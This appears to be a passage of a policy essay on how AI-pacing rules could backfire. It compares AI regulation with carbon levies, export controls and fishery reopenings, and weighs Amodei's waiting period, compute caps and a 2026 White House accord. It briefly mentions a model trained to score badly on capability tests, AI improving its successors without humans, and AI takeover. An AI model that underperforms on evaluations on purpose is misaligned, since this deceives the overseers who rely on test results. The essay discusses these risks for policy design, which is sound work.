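It is too early to tell whether the levy works, because importers don't start buying certificates for their 2026 emissions until February 2027. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled estimates from 25 economic studies and found an average leakage rate of 14 percent without a border charge and 6 percent with one. But most of these estimates came from models, which can miss some ways around a levy. For example, a foreign company could send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The levy also adds paperwork and has angered trading partners. A similar charge on AI would be harder to set, because nobody knows how much harm to expect from a given AI model.

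A third approach is to control a supply that every developer needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. Japan and the United States also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, so Chinese factories can't easily buy the same machines elsewhere. Huawei's manufacturer has had difficulty matching TSMC, which suggests that the controls work. But they reduce the suppliers' sales, encourage China to develop its own machines, and depend on all three governments continuing to cooperate.

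### Covering the substitutes

If a rule lists specific products, suppliers can make something similar that isn't on the list. American drug officials had this problem with fentanyl, because chemists altered the molecule faster than officials could ban each version. In February 2018 officials banned the whole family of related chemicals. Law enforcement encounters with these variants fell by about 90 percent between 2016–17 and 2018–19, according to the US Government Accountability Office. But overdose deaths kept rising, because dealers still sold ordinary fentanyl, and some later turned to nitazenes, an unrelated family of strong opioids. The broad ban also made it harder for scientists to study chemicals that might have had medical uses.

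An AI law can define the models it covers by what they can do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring capability with an index that combines many benchmarks, including some private tests to make cheating harder. This would cover a strong model that took little compute to train. But a developer can't know a model's score until after training, and might train the model to do badly on the tests. A law could use compute to decide which models need testing, then use the results to decide which need stricter safeguards.

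Because training keeps getting more efficient, the compute threshold would have to fall regularly to keep covering the same capability. It would then apply to more and more small developers, some of whose models pose little danger. The Montreal Protocol has a useful procedure for such updates. With a two-thirds vote, its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. But frequent updates give companies a reason to rush models out before each one takes effect, unless the new rules also apply to existing models.

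The law also has to cover models that a company uses only internally. Otherwise a developer could avoid the rules by keeping its strongest model unreleased and using it to design the next one. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause protects the public from misuse but doesn't stop the company from using the models itself. California already requires the largest developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. There is little evidence yet on whether this makes them more careful. Stronger oversight would require companies to show inspectors some of their most valuable secrets.

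### Setting floors for developers and deployers

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak standard for the finished product can lead the developer of the underlying AI to cut back on safety. The remedy is a minimum standard for each company. American regulators do this in aviation, approving both the design of an aircraft and the airline that flies it. US airlines went almost 16 years, from 2009 to 2025, without a major fatal crash, though better technology and training also contributed.

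The Boeing 737 MAX shows why regulators need to properly enforce safety standards for AI developers, even when the companies using their models have standards of their own. Regulators had left much of the plane's safety review to Boeing, which did not describe a new flight-control system in the pilots' manuals. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The airlines could not protect passengers from a flaw they didn't know about, and a hospital software company could be in the same position if the AI model it uses has a hidden flaw. However, enforcing two sets of standards costs more than enforcing one, and small companies may struggle to meet theirs.

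### Ending a pause in stages

Maryland banned fishing for striped bass in 1985 after the population collapsed. Many of the boats remained when the fish began to recover, so a full reopening could have undone the progress. The state instead reopened the fishery in 1990 with short seasons and strict catch limits, and regulators declared the population restored in 1995. Fish can recover if people leave them alone, but AI gets safer during a pause only if researchers learn something. Each stage of lifting a pause should therefore depend on the results of safety tests as well as the date. This delays useful models, and regulators might never agree that the tests are good enough.

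A rule can also limit how much of the accumulated compute developers use for research at first. Suppose a company spent half of its compute on improving its models before a one-year pause, and its total compute quadrupled during the pause. It would restart at its old pace if the rule capped that share at:

50% ÷ 4 = 12.5%

The rest could go to customers and safety research. This would prevent a sudden jump in research compute, but not a jump caused by better algorithms. By the logic of Gan's model, it would also make an early pause less useful if safety research fails.

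*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. A company might still label ordinary research as safety work, so Lifland and colleagues would require it to publish the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. Companies would have little reason to pass off valuable research as safety work if competitors could read the results.

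### Noticing a backfire in time

Scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11 emissions by measuring the chemical in the air. Official production figures would not have revealed them, since factories breaking the ban had no reason to report their output. To learn whether an AI rule has backfired, regulators similarly need information about companies the rule doesn't cover. They could track chip sales, require cloud providers to identify large customers, and run the same safety tests on covered and uncovered models. They should start before announcing the rule, so that a rush to act before it takes effect doesn't distort the comparison. Such monitoring is expensive and raises concerns about privacy and trade secrets.

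Lawmakers can also decide in advance when to revise a rule. If regulators think displaced activity could be up to twice as harmful as before, they need to act before half of it reappears, so they might set the trigger at 30 percent.

A trigger is useful only if it leads to a real change. Under the US Clean Air Act, states must prepare backup measures that start automatically if an area misses its deadline for cleaner air. For years the Environmental Protection Agency accepted measures that states had already introduced, until courts rejected this in 2016 and 2021.

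### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for frontier developers in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but says the industry should slow down enough to manage the risks. His rules would require companies to assess those risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Companies would also have to accept outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

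The most unusual proposal would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. A regulator could extend this wait substantially. The aim is to stop AI from building ever stronger successors without human involvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

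In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated what these waits would achieve. The figures below are medians from those forecasts, which are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
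| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Under Amodei's plan, companies could not avoid the rules by keeping a model for internal use, because the risk assessments and the waiting period both apply before release. To protect against a weak standard, Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling," with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that followed the law could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both ideas but considers even Anthropic's own safety practices badly inadequate.

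Companies could still substitute several small upgrades for one large one, because the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities." Suppose the law defines this as a gain of 10 points on an index. A company could gain 12 points without waiting by releasing three successive models that each gain 4. To prevent this, a regulator could compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, so that small gains add up. Lifland's forecasts assume that the wait applies to every improvement, even small ones, so a law with this loophole would cause less delay than forecast.

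Companies might also rush to finish a model before the law took effect. If the law didn't cover models already in use, rushing could let each company avoid one wait of up to 90 days, a small gain compared with an exemption that lasts for years. Catching up after a wait is less of a concern than after a full pause, because companies could keep doing research with their older models. But if safety research achieves little, a wait could still add risk by lengthening the most dangerous stages of development, as a rule restricting researchers to old models did in Gan's scenario.

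The greatest risk is that dangerous work shifts to China. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up about 30 to 80 percent of that lead if Chinese developers kept their current pace. Amodei wants tighter export controls to hold them back and, according to Mowshowitz, supports three bills known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American companies' methods. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be.

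Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead will last, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei objects that authoritarian countries must not be the first to build powerful AI, and thinks good choices can make the risks very small.

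Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The delay may be more useful for improving security, which was one of its main purposes.

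### The AI Futures Project's stricter options

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues described four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI, listed roughly from easiest to hardest. They would start with the simplest and move to better but harder ones, choosing between the second and the third.

| Option | What companies must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | Companies could catch up quickly afterwards |
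| Minimum shares of compute | Use perhaps 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | More efficient research could get around the limit |
| Older models only | Use only models that finished training perhaps 9 months earlier for AI research | Companies could keep improving the older models |
| Limit on risk | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below, say, 1% a month | Assessors would have to rely heavily on judgment |

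The "older models only" option would make Amodei's waiting period three to four and a half times as long. The shares of compute would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Larsen and Dean later proposed a looser cap of 15 percent, which they estimate would delay a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research by about a year if it started in January 2027. They think even that would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to prepare a more lasting policy.

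A limit on risk comes closest to controlling the harm. It lets companies advance when they can do so safely, and they gain nothing by switching to an equally risky method. But Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it more easily than the other options, because risk estimates are subjective. In Gan's scenario, a monthly cap on risk in one country made the world less safe when a rival kept racing. A cap on compute is easier to verify, but it limits both safe and dangerous research.

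In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht sees an advantage in rules that can adjust the speed of AI development. Leicht thinks pausing completely and then resuming in a worse position would be a "blunder," but also warns that if nobody works out practical rules now, policymakers will adopt a flawed version later.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and much less strict. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to in December.

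| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting |

The frontier AI safety accord signed by President Trump and tech companies gives companies little reason to rush, because it neither bans anything nor exempts older models. It also covers models before their release, since companies are to monitor them "during training and deployment," including for unauthorized hacking, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

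Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, and no Chinese company signed. If the accord became burdensome to follow, work could shift to companies that hadn't signed. This seems unlikely at present because the accord requires so little.

The accord's main weakness is its standards. Each company sets its own minimum and hires its own auditor, and the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. Because the accord applies to the developers, it is not the kind of weak rule that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model. It could still leave the public less safe if Congress treated it as a reason not to pass a stronger law.

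Supporters of the accord prefer cooperation to regulation. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The vice president also favored working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A voluntary agreement is faster, since the companies set their first deadlines within about ten weeks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms less favorably as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed the accord but said at the time that how to address the risks was "still under discussion."

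An experiment in India suggests how to make the audits more reliable. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

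An AI auditor who depends on a company for future work has the same reason to overlook problems. Independence alone won't make an AI audit accurate, though, because AI safety is harder to measure than smoke. Without waiting for Congress, the six companies could pay into a shared fund and let someone else choose their auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord allows for its measures to become law eventually. A law could require the same arrangement of every frontier developer, including those that didn't sign.
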